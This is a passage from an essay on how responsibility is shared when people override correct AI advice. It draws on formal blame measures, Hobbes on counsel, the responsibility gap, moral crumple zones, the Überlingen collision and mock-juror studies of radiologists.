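Similarly, suppose a hospital radiologist reports no bleed on a night when the system for sending urgent warnings to the ward is down. Even if the radiologist had reported a bleed, the warning would not have arrived. In a model that contains only the report and the state of the system, each was enough for the harm, so the radiologist and the broken system both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

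But nobody sent a warning that night, so the system never lost one. If we add one variable to the model, for whether a warning was lost, the hospital's degree for the broken system falls from 1/2 to 0, although the facts are the same. Its degree is then equal to Billy's. The radiologist's degree becomes 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the modeller allows a hypothetical in which a warning gets through a broken system.

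Halpern considers this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the events. That is fair, and the fuller model does seem better in this example. But in a real dispute, the radiologist and the hospital would each have a reason to favour a different model, and they couldn't use the formula to decide between them.

### What the radiologist could have known

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame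 of 1/10.

For the radiologist in the opening example, the chance that a clear-looking scan hides a bleed was about 1.1% without the AI and 9% after a flag. If a missed bleed always leads to the patient being given the drug and harmed, these chances are also the degrees of blame for reporting "no bleed", about 0.01 and 0.09. With a product as accurate as Aidoc's was in Stockholm, the degree after a flag would be at least 0.3. Once everyone knows there was a bleed, the same calculation gives a degree of 1.

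Someone still has to decide which state of knowledge to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor knew, but high if it is based on what the doctor should have known. If a hospital never told a radiologist how often the product's flags were right, the radiologist could argue that even a careful person would not have known the risk was 30% rather than 3%.

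Chockler and Halpern also use "blame" as a technical term, and they acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and what else the person could have done. A degree of blame of 0.09 does not include the harm of withholding the drug from the other 91% of patients, which a judgment of whether the radiologist acted badly would have to consider.

### Dividing one harm among several parties

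Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, define how blameworthy a group is for an outcome that its members could have avoided by working together. They then divide that blameworthiness among the members using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, so that the shares add up to the group's total. In a simple case without uncertainty, imagine the parties agreeing one at a time to do their part to prevent the harm. A party's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its agreement is the one that makes prevention possible.

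Suppose the radiologist could have prevented the injury alone, by taking a slower second look. The hospital and the developer could have prevented it only together, the developer by building a version with fewer false flags and the hospital by installing it. The three parties can be arranged in six orders. The radiologist makes the difference in the four orders where the radiologist comes first or second. The hospital makes the difference only in the order developer, hospital, radiologist, and the developer only in the order hospital, developer, radiologist.

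| | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 1 | 2/3 |
| Hospital | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Developer | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The radiologist's share is the largest because they could have acted alone. It has nothing to do with how carelessly anyone behaved.

The shares also depend on which safeguards we count as available. If the hospital could have prevented the injury on its own, by sending every overridden flag to a second radiologist, its share rises to 1/2, the first radiologist's falls to 1/2, and the developer's falls to 0. The developer's share falls even though its product is no better, because the hospital had another way to make up for the product's faults and did not use it.

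### The human share of the decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that Chockler and Halpern's measure is calculated after the fact, for one known set of actions. A system's designer needs to know how much its user will contribute on average in future cases. Douer and Meyer measure this contribution by how unpredictable the final decision remains once we know the machine's output.

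Their unit is *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a decision has possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a user who has the final say, the human share is

share = H(decision, given the AI's output) / H(decision)

Suppose that an AI flags a bleed on half of all scans, and that a radiologist disagrees with it at random in 11% of cases, equally often in each direction. The radiologist reports a bleed on half of the scans, so the entropy of the decision is 1 bit. The entropy that remains once the AI's output is known is −0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11, or 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 bits, so the radiologist's share is 0.50/1, or about one half.

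| How often the radiologist departs from the AI | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of cases | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 11% | 50% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

A radiologist who always contradicts the AI has a 0% share of the responsibility, because their decisions can be predicted from its output just as well as if they always agreed with it. A radiologist who ignores the scans and tosses a coin has a 100% share.

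The measure does not depend on whether overrides are right. If the AI misclassifies 11% of scans, a radiologist who overrides it on exactly those scans makes no mistakes. A colleague who instead overrides the same number of correct outputs misclassifies 22% of scans. If both spread their overrides evenly over flagged and unflagged scans, each has a 50% share.

The share also doesn't measure how much the AI influenced anyone. The radiologist from the opening example reads every scan without regard to the flags, yet has a share of only 64%, because the radiologist and the AI often detect the same bleeds. If both were always right, the radiologist's share would be 0% even if they had never looked at the flags. This fits Douer and Meyer's description of the measure as the person's *unique* contribution, since a perfect reader adds nothing to a perfect AI. But it would be odd to conclude that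 such a radiologist was not responsible for their reports.

The measure is more useful for system design. Douer and Meyer calculated the share of causal responsibility held by a rational user who makes the best use of an automated system, using the example of a weapon that needs human approval to fire. They used d′ to measure how well the user and the system could each tell targets from other objects. When the system's d′ was more than twice the user's, the user's share fell below 20%. A rule that a human must approve every decision can therefore make that person answerable for results they have very little effect on.

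The calculation assumes that the user knows how good the system is and that neither the user nor the system changes. It also divides responsibility for the decision only between the user and the system, so a hospital can't use it to work out how to split the system's share with the developer.

### Calculated, measured and felt shares

Real users are less rational than this, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated shares with what people did and how responsible they felt. In the experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's verdict.

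The heights of good and defective items overlapped a lot for half of the students, which made them poor judges. The other half had an easier version. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly. The researchers calculated each student's actual share of responsibility from their decisions, then asked how much the students felt they had contributed.

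| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor judge | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good judge | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judge | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is for poor judges with an accurate system, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. This made their results worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the light. The researchers found that these students overestimated their own ability relative to the system's, much like the people who discounted good advice in the experiments described earlier. A large human share can therefore indicate under-reliance.

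In a second experiment, 30 students all did the harder version, using two systems with the same d′. One system had a much lower threshold for a red light. It showed a red light for 99.6% of the defective items but also for 65% of the good ones, so only about half of its red lights were correct. The calculated human share rose from 12% with the ordinary system to 73% with this one, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%.

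The developer usually chooses the threshold, and can increase the user's share of causal responsibility by choosing one that produces more false alarms. The user does then contribute more to the decisions, but it would be perverse to blame the developer less for that reason.

Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation was 0.98 between the calculated and measured shares and 0.94 between the measured shares and how much students felt they had contributed. The shares therefore rose and fell together, but they did not always match, as the jump from 12% to 46% shows. How much students felt they had contributed also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had done.

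Observers may judge responsibility differently from the people doing the task. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one student in each of 30 pairs did the inspection task while the other watched. Both gave similar ratings overall, but the observers took too little account of the system's abilities when judging the other student's responsibility, while the students doing the task tended to blame bad results on the system rather than on their own limitations.

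### When the AI decides which cases a person sees

In these experiments a person made every decision. Some systems instead decide the easy cases themselves and hand only the uncertain ones to a person. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to assign responsibility in such systems. (They call handing a case over "flagging" it, which is different from flagging a bleed.)

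They use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, which lets them change one variable and recalculate the rest. In their medical example, the AI produces a diagnosis and a confidence level from an X-ray. If its confidence is high enough, its diagnosis is final. Otherwise, a doctor looks at the X-ray and the AI's output and decides.

Qi and colleagues first judge the arrangement as a whole. Its blameworthiness is the increase in the chance of a wrong decision compared with leaving every case to the doctor, or zero if there is no increase. If errors rise from 5% to 7%, for example, the blameworthiness is 2 percentage points. They then reduce this figure if the system saves money or time, but they do not specify the size of the reduction, which leaves open how much saving would justify the extra errors.

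To assign a particular error, they ask what the doctor would have decided without the AI.

| | AI handed the case over | AI decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would have made the same error without the AI | Doctor | AI and whoever designed the hand-over rule |
| Doctor would have been right without the AI | AI and whoever designed the hand-over rule | AI and whoever designed the hand-over rule |

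An AI cannot pay compensation, so in practice a company or a hospital would have to pay the AI's share. The method does not determine which. Either could have designed the hand-over rule, since a hospital might set the confidence threshold itself.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A strong image-recognition model stood in for the doctor, and a weaker one served as the AI. The system made 158 errors. The "doctor" was responsible for 2 of them, in cases the AI had handed over. The AI and the designers were responsible for the other 156, because the AI had decided those cases alone.

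In 83 of those 156 cases, however, the "doctor" would have made the same mistake. Handing these cases over would have changed nothing, so not doing so fails the but-for test. Qi and colleagues accept this, but they hold AI systems to a standard of always considering whether asking a human might help. That may be a good rule, since it gives designers a reason to make their systems less overconfident, but it is a judgment about what AI systems should do rather than a calculation of what they caused.

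The method gives odd results when the AI's advice is correct. In the opening case the radiologist reads every scan, which amounts to the AI handing over every case. If this radiologist would have missed the bleed without the AI, the method assigns the error entirely to them, even if the hospital allowed only twenty seconds per scan. The radiologist who treats a correct "no bleed" as an all-clear misses a skull fracture that they would have spotted alone. The method's definitions assign responsibility for that error to the AI and the designers, although the AI was right that there was no bleed.

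### A share of what?

The radiologist in the opening example has a degree of responsibility of 1 for one injury in hindsight, a degree of blame of 0.09 for one decision in advance, and a ResQu share of 64% on average over a thousand reports. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things, but anyone who quotes one of them as "the radiologist's share of responsibility" needs to specify what it measures.

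*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) argues that dividing credit for AI-assisted mathematical research into human and machine percentages has no stable meaning unless one specifies the quantity being measured, such as time spent or amount of text. The contributions may also depend on each other, as when a person's idea makes an AI's result possible and that result makes the rest of the person's proof possible. Similarly, a patient may mention a symptom only because a chatbot asked, and get the right advice only because they mentioned it.

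Even for a single set of conversations, the split between human and AI depends on what one counts. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced who had shaped the goals in 638 records of people working with AI models. The models' share was 11–26% overall, but considerably higher for concrete, lower-level requirements. When participants in a separate study saw such an analysis of their own work, their estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. If an investigator asked a doctor how much of a treatment plan had come from the AI, the doctor might therefore give a sincere answer that was badly wrong.

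Better records of who contributed what would help, but *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that they can only provide evidence and cannot determine who is responsible when a judgment that an AI helped to shape causes harm. Suppose a radiologist at each of two hospitals overrides a correct AI flag, and a patient is injured in each case. One hospital had told its radiologists how reliable the flags were and given them time for a second look, and the other had done neither. If a second look would have saved both patients, the two radiologists were equally decisive, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

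Norms affect these calculations only if someone includes them. Halpern notes that people more readily call something a cause when it departs from what is normal, meaning either what usually happens or what a rule requires. When a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, people may count the belt as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but blame the force of the crash if it met the standard. Similarly, a hospital's lack of a second reader looks like a cause of the injury if hospitals are supposed to have one, and like part of the background otherwise. The model can be built on either assumption, so whoever builds it must first decide what the hospital should have done.

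## What advisor and decision-maker owe each other

A radiologist who overrides a correct AI flag may have been careless or just unlucky. To tell which, we need to know what they should have done with the flag and what they could fairly expect from whoever supplied it. On one view, an advisor owes only honest advice, and the decision-maker alone is responsible for the decision. On another, an advisor must also take reasonable steps to make sure people understand it.

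### The argument for sole responsibility

Suppose a man is putting up a bookshelf at home, and an AI correctly tells him that it needs a third bracket. He understands this, has a spare bracket and plenty of time, and uses two anyway. The shelf falls and breaks his vases. He seems to be the only person responsible, because he had the advice and was free to follow it or not.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes separates counsel from command, though both can come in the words "do this". People who command give no reason except their own will, while people who counsel give reasons about how the listener would benefit. A person can therefore be obliged to obey a command but not to follow counsel, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". Hobbes adds that people who ask for advice can't fairly punish the advisor for it, since by asking they allowed the advisor to say whatever seemed best.

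Hobbes leaves people free to reject counsel because they bear the loss themselves. That reason applies to the bookshelf but not to the brain scan, where the patient suffers if the radiologist ignores good advice. A radiologist who dismisses a flag for no good reason wrongs the patient, even though the AI had no authority to give orders.

Advice can also become almost an order. Hobbes says that if someone promises to follow counsel, it takes on the nature of a command. A hospital that disciplines staff for overriding its AI makes the AI's advice much like a command too. The radiologists who told Del Gaizo and colleagues that they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI may not have felt free to reject its advice.

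### Did they know enough, and could they have done otherwise?

The other two premises are that the decision-maker chose freely and had the advice. In *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article on learning machines, Matthias draws on earlier philosophers to state that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among suitable alternatives.

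A decision-maker can see correct advice without knowing what it means. A patient may be unable to pick the correct diagnosis from a list, and a radiologist may not know how often the AI's flags are right. Decision-makers can also lack control, as when a radiologist with twenty seconds per scan knows that a flag deserves a second look but has no time to give it one.

Being hurried or confused is not always an excuse, because whoever caused the shortage of time or knowledge should bear more of the responsibility for what it led to. A radiologist who chats for an hour and then rushes through the last twenty scans is responsible for the rush, but one who rushes because the hospital assigned twice the normal number of scans is not. Likewise, a user who notices that an answer is confusing and could clear it up with one question has some responsibility for not asking.

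### Making sure people understand

The argument for giving the advisor more duties is that people who misread advice usually don't know it, so they can't correct the mistake, but the advisor can often anticipate it.

Suppose a million people read a chatbot's instructions for taking a medicine, and a thousand of them misunderstand the same sentence. The developer can find this out by testing the sentence on users, and can then rewrite it in an afternoon. For users to prevent those errors themselves, all million would have to double-check every sentence, because none of them knows which one is the problem.

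Hobbes thought it was a counsellor's job to lay out the consequences of an action so that the listener is "truly and evidently informed", and he condemned "obscure, confused, and ambiguous expressions". He also thought a good counsellor's interests must not conflict with the listener's. So his distinction between counsel and command leaves the choice to the listener but doesn't excuse an advisor who explains things badly.

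This duty covers misreadings that the advisor can foresee and prevent with reasonable effort, which excludes many strange ones. It doesn't require a warning about everything that could go wrong, because people soon ignore warnings that appear every time, like the dosing tool's kidney note, which appeared for every patient.

A failure by the advisor doesn't excuse one by the decision-maker. If a developer buries a warning and a doctor who has plenty of time doesn't read to the end, both have done something wrong.

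### Explaining and pressing

An advisor who is responsible for whether people understand may conclude that anyone who refuses the advice hasn't understood it yet. The advisor would then have a reason to repeat the advice, exaggerate the danger or hide the alternatives until the person gives in. This manipulation takes away the free choice that makes people responsible for their decisions.

Hobbes had a similar worry about what he called exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed". People who exhort play on the listener's passions instead of reasoning carefully about consequences, and Hobbes suspected them of serving their own interests. He thought them corrupt as counsellors even when their advice was good, like a judge who takes money for a just sentence. This description would fit a developer that makes its chatbot pushy because users who obey it are more likely to keep paying, even if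 the chatbot's advice is good.

The objection is a good reason to limit the advisor's duty to making sure people understand the advice, whether or not they agree with it. One test is whether they can say what the advice is and what is likely to happen if they ignore it. The man with the headache has understood if he says, "You think I may have a bleed that could kill me tonight, but I'm staying at home." If he says, "You think it's probably a migraine," the chatbot should try again in plainer words. This is consistent with developers' written rules that let a model voice a concern and then respect the user's choice.

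More pressure is justifiable when a decision puts someone else at risk. The man may refuse to go to hospital, but the radiologist has no similar right to take risks with a patient. A hospital could send every AI flag that a radiologist overrides to a second radiologist. This wouldn't manipulate the first radiologist, because it openly changes who has the final say and doesn't interfere with anyone's reasoning.

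### Advisor and advisee as a "we"

In *Guided by Voices*, Wiland (2021) argues that people who give and take advice can act together and share responsibility for what they do. Wiland also argues that we can accept other people's moral judgments without losing anything, and that taking advice is sometimes the only way to act well. For example, if a beginner crosses a glacier by stepping exactly where a guide says, both can naturally say "we got across". If the guide picks a bad route and the beginner falls, the beginner isn't solely responsible.

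A common objection to taking a moral judgment on trust is that the person doesn't understand *why* the action is right. Someone who returns a wallet only because a friend said to has done the right thing, but arguably deserves less credit than someone who saw the reason. This lack of understanding matters less for factual advice, such as whether a scan shows a bleed.

Giving advice also probably doesn't always make someone a participant. A lawyer who tells a client that a contract is legal hasn't joined the business venture, and may not care whether the client signs. Acting together seems to require some shared aim, and it is unclear whether an AI system can share one.

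The idea's main limitation here is that it applies most naturally to advice that people follow. A radiologist who rejects an AI's flag hasn't formed a "we" with the people behind it. If those people share responsibility for the override, it must be because of something they did or failed to do, such as hiding how reliable the flags were.

### When the advisor is a machine

It may not be appropriate to blame an AI system. It can't pay compensation, and it is unclear whether punishing it would mean anything. Some philosophers conclude that when an AI takes over work people used to do, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

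Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*. If an ordinary machine works as specified, we hold the operator responsible, because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect and so has control over the machine. If the machine is faulty, we hold the manufacturer responsible. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither can predict. One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias argues that nobody can justly blame the programmers when it diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, provided that they had made its limits clear.

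Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the system is meant for places without an expert. In most of the cases considered here, however, a person does make the final decision, so that person getting all the blame is a greater danger than nobody getting any.

Correct advice also raises a different problem from the one Matthias had in mind, which was who answers for a mysterious error inside the machine. When the advice is right, the failure is that a person didn't use it well, and developers can find out how often that happens. Matthias rejects statistics as a way to settle responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. But a developer who knows that one user in five overlooks a warning has good reason to move it, even without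 knowing which users those are.

Philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap make a similar point about errors. A company that releases a system knowing it will sometimes make mistakes is responsible for taking that risk, even if it couldn't foresee the particular mistake, much as the owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the machine if it failed to advertise the dangers, but treats it as a separate issue.

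The deniers can add that if everyone took enough care, the harm was an accident, and blameless accidents are nothing new. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. This argument seems right about blame, but a victim might want more than someone to blame. Even if nobody deserves blame for an injury, a hospital can still owe the patient an explanation and have a duty to prevent the next one.

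If the AI can't have an advisor's duties, the most sensible rule is to give each duty to whoever controls that part of the advice. The developer should test the AI's wording for misreadings, and the hospital should make sure that advice arrives in time and tell staff what to do when they disagree with it. When people use a chatbot at home, there is often no organisation between them and the developer, so the developer has both sets of duties.

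### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators overrode a safety system that was working correctly. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor, and backup pumps started automatically. No instrument showed the reactor's water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off. Much of the early news coverage blamed human error.

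The operators' mistake made the accident much worse, as Elish acknowledges. But the designers had not given them the information they needed to see that the pumps were responding correctly. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident began.

Correct advice can steer people away from the right action. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot stopped working. A pilot pulled the nose up, and a recorded voice correctly warned that the plane was stalling. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the nose rose so far that the computer treated the speed readings as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if lowering the nose had been a mistake. All 228 people on board died. The pilots failed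 to apply a basic part of their training, but the designers had given them a warning that stopped when the stall was at its worst.

Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish's evidence comes mostly from news reports and official inquiries, so it shows who was blamed rather than how much blame each person deserved.

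### When to look again

People who override correct advice deserve blame if they took too little care. How much care is enough depends on what a second look costs and what it might achieve. Write *p* for the chance that there really is a bleed, H for the harm that finding it would avert, and *c* for the cost of looking again, including the delay for patients who turn out to have no bleed. If a second look would always find the bleed, its expected benefit is *p* × H, so it is worth taking whenever

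c < p × H

If half of the AI's flags are false, *p* is 1/2 for someone with only the flag to go on. Refusing to look again is then unreasonable whenever a second look costs less than half the harm it would avert. The figure is lower for a radiologist who has already read the scan carefully and seen nothing, because that reading is evidence too. With the numbers from the opening example:

| What the radiologist knows | Chance of a bleed | A second look is worth it if it costs less than |
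|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the scan | 50% | 1/2 of the harm |
| The AI flagged it, but a careful reading found nothing | 9% | 1/11 of the harm |
| There is no AI, and a careful reading found nothing | 1.1% | 1/90 of the harm |

Suppose the burden of a second look is 2% of the harm it could prevent. Without an AI, the radiologist can reasonably move on after one careful reading. If an AI flags something, they should look again, even though the flag is probably wrong. They can reasonably disagree with the AI, but only after taking the flag seriously.

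A second look may also miss the bleed, because whatever hid it the first time may hide it again. If a second look finds only a share *d* of missed bleeds, the condition becomes *c* < *p* × *d* × H. If *c* is 2% of H and the chance of a bleed is 9%, looking again is worthwhile only if it would find at least 22% of the bleeds that the first reading missed. A tired radiologist rereading the same image may not find that many, but a colleague or a different kind of scan might. A second look can also do harm by leading the radiologist to report a bleed that isn't there, and *c* should include that risk.

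The hospital largely determines how burdensome a second look is. If a colleague is on call, a second opinion may take two minutes, but if forty scans are waiting, every extra minute delays other patients. A radiologist who reasonably skips the second look because of the queue has done nothing wrong, and the hospital should have to justify the queue.

Imagine three radiologists who each report "no bleed" on a flagged scan. The first looks again, asks a colleague and still misses a real bleed, which is bad luck. The second carelessly dismisses the flag in two seconds and also misses a bleed. The third dismisses the flag just as quickly and carelessly, but the flag is false, so no one is harmed. Of the 98 overrides in the opening example, 89 turn out to be right, so a hospital that investigates only the overrides that hurt someone will overlook most of the careless ones.

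### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and, if a collision is imminent, instructs pilots to climb or descend. The two planes' systems coordinate these instructions, called *resolution advisories*, so that if one is to climb, the other is to descend.

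A controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes, which were at the same altitude and on crossing paths. He noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed them to climb, while the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. According to the timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out, "It says 'climb'", and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and both planes descended until they collided.

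In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators, BFU, named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under the international procedures, TCAS "assists pilots", who kept full authority to use their own judgment. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. One passage in the Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, while another prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction.

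The argument for holding the pilots solely responsible is weak. They had the correct advice from TCAS, but they had seconds to choose between it and a conflicting instruction from the controller, which was normally binding. They had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator. The investigators thought that the pilot in command may not have known that the other plane would receive the opposite instruction. If the pilot didn't know this, the danger of descending would have been hard to see. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't also told the Boeing's crew to descend.

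The pilots were also partly to blame. The Tupolev crew's manual plainly prohibited what they did, so the FAA is too generous to them when it summarises the findings as showing that both crews followed the procedures their airlines had trained them to follow. The Tupolev's copilot also questioned the descent twice, but the pilot in command didn't act on his concern.

A duty to look again would not have helped. The planes were closing at about 360 metres per second, and checking with the controller or searching the sky would have used up the time needed to climb. The crew did search, but the controller had told them the other plane was to their right when it was to their left. When checking advice could do almost as much harm as it could prevent, someone has to decide in advance which advice to follow, and the regulators, the manufacturer and the airline all had years to do that.

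They also had some warning. In January 2001, a controller in Japan mixed up two flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then instructed the crew to climb, but they kept descending towards another plane, which was following its own TCAS instruction to descend. They avoided a collision with a sudden manoeuvre that seriously injured nine people. The misuse of correct advice that led to the Überlingen disaster was therefore foreseeable at least 17 months beforehand.

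The controller had been let down as well. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air-navigation company, had tolerated this arrangement for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alert. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. It gave three managers suspended one-year sentences, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), and fined a fourth person, who had been in charge of the maintenance work. It acquitted four others, including the controller who had been on a break, as The Independent reported. (The controller on duty was dead by then, killed by a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash.)

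Skyguide's managers had blamed its controllers for the 2002 air collision. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* quotes the judge's reply that none of the accused could excuse themselves by saying that "another person could have prevented the disaster". This principle is sound for AI advice too. If a hospital gives its radiologists no time for a second look when an AI flags a bleed, it can't excuse itself by saying that a more careful radiologist would have caught it. However, the court tried only Skyguide's staff, so its verdict doesn't settle how much responsibility the pilots, the manufacturer or the regulators had.

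Three months after the crash, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, strengthened its rules in March 2003, effective that November. In Hobbes's terms, the changes moved TCAS advice much closer to a command. Pilots now have much less excuse for descending against a TCAS instruction to climb, but they are also much less to blame for the result if they obey an instruction that is wrong.

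The developers also changed the system, no longer assuming that everyone would follow correct advice. A version published in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more situations, including some in which one crew does the opposite of what it should.

Hospitals shouldn't simply copy the rule for pilots. That rule works because TCAS coordinates both planes and because, as the investigators put it, a pilot has "no better basis for his decision" in those last seconds. A radiologist often has a better basis, such as the patient's history, and usually has time to ask a colleague.

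## How observers assign blame, and how expected blame changes decisions

The court that tried Skyguide's staff could draw on a long official investigation, but most people who judge a decision know far less. They hear that an AI was right, that someone overrode it and that a patient was harmed. Several experiments have tested how people assign blame in such cases. Expected blame can also affect decisions before anyone is harmed, because a doctor who expects to be blamed for overriding an AI may agree with it when overriding would be better for the patient.

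### A missed bleed before mock jurors

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues (2025) gave 652 members of the public a story much like the opening case, in which a patient sues a radiologist for missing a bleed on a brain scan. Another 682 people read about a radiologist who missed a cancer in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, what it had found and whether the story gave its error rate. Each participant then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

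| What the story said about the AI | Sided with the patient (bleed) | Sided with the patient (cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, the share siding with the patient against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share was slightly lower than with no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

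Jurors could have had good reasons for this. Someone who has been warned by a flag should take more care. The flag also suggests that the bleed was visible on the scan, although software can detect bleeds that careful radiologists miss, as it did in Stockholm.

In the bleed story, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell by 24 points when they knew that half of the AI's flags were false. Without that information, jurors may have assumed that the AI was almost always right, which would make overriding it look reckless. Bernstein, who suspects something like this, told Brown University that people often fall into the trap of "thinking that AI is magic". In the cancer story, error rates moved opinion in the same direction but by only 6 or 7 points, which could be chance with roughly 135 people in each group.

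Jurors who knew the error rate may have overcorrected and been too lenient. A flag that is right half the time is still a serious warning. For the radiologist in the opening example, it raised the chance that a clear-looking scan hid a bleed from 1.1% to 9%. If jurors were judging radiologists by the risk they took, they should have been harsher on one who dismissed such a flag than on one who had no flag. In the bleed story they were, if anything, slightly more lenient. The researchers suggest that merely being reminded that an AI can be wrong makes people more forgiving of human error, which would mean that jurors were not really using the error rate to estimate the risk.

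The choice of accuracy figure could also sway a jury. The hypothetical AI from the opening example catches 90% of bleeds, and half of its flags are false. Both figures are accurate, but a patient's lawyer would quote the first and the radiologist's lawyer would quote the second.

### One look or two

In a follow-up preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group tested whether the radiologist's own conduct matters. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a bleed and that the radiologist had reported none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, they read it first without the AI and then again with its result. In the first version, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce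 Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the second figure is close to the 56.3% from the earlier study's version without AI.

Before reading the story, jurors learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. They may have been rewarding diligence, since two readings show more care than one and a second look is often worth taking when an AI has flagged a scan.

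But the extra reading may have done little for the patient. Suppose a second look finds 30% of the bleeds that the first one missed. For flagged scans that look clear, the chance of a hidden bleed would then fall from about 9% to about 7%. That improvement is small compared with the 22-point drop in the share of jurors who found fault, so jurors may have been responding partly to how the procedure looked.

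In the two-reading version, the radiologist also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the preprint acknowledges that this alone might explain the result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like "passive deference to the machine", although the radiologist had just contradicted the AI. The experiment did not ask participants for their reasons, so it can't show which explanation is right. A better test would include a radiologist who reads the scan twice after seeing the flag, and another whose second reading lasts two seconds.

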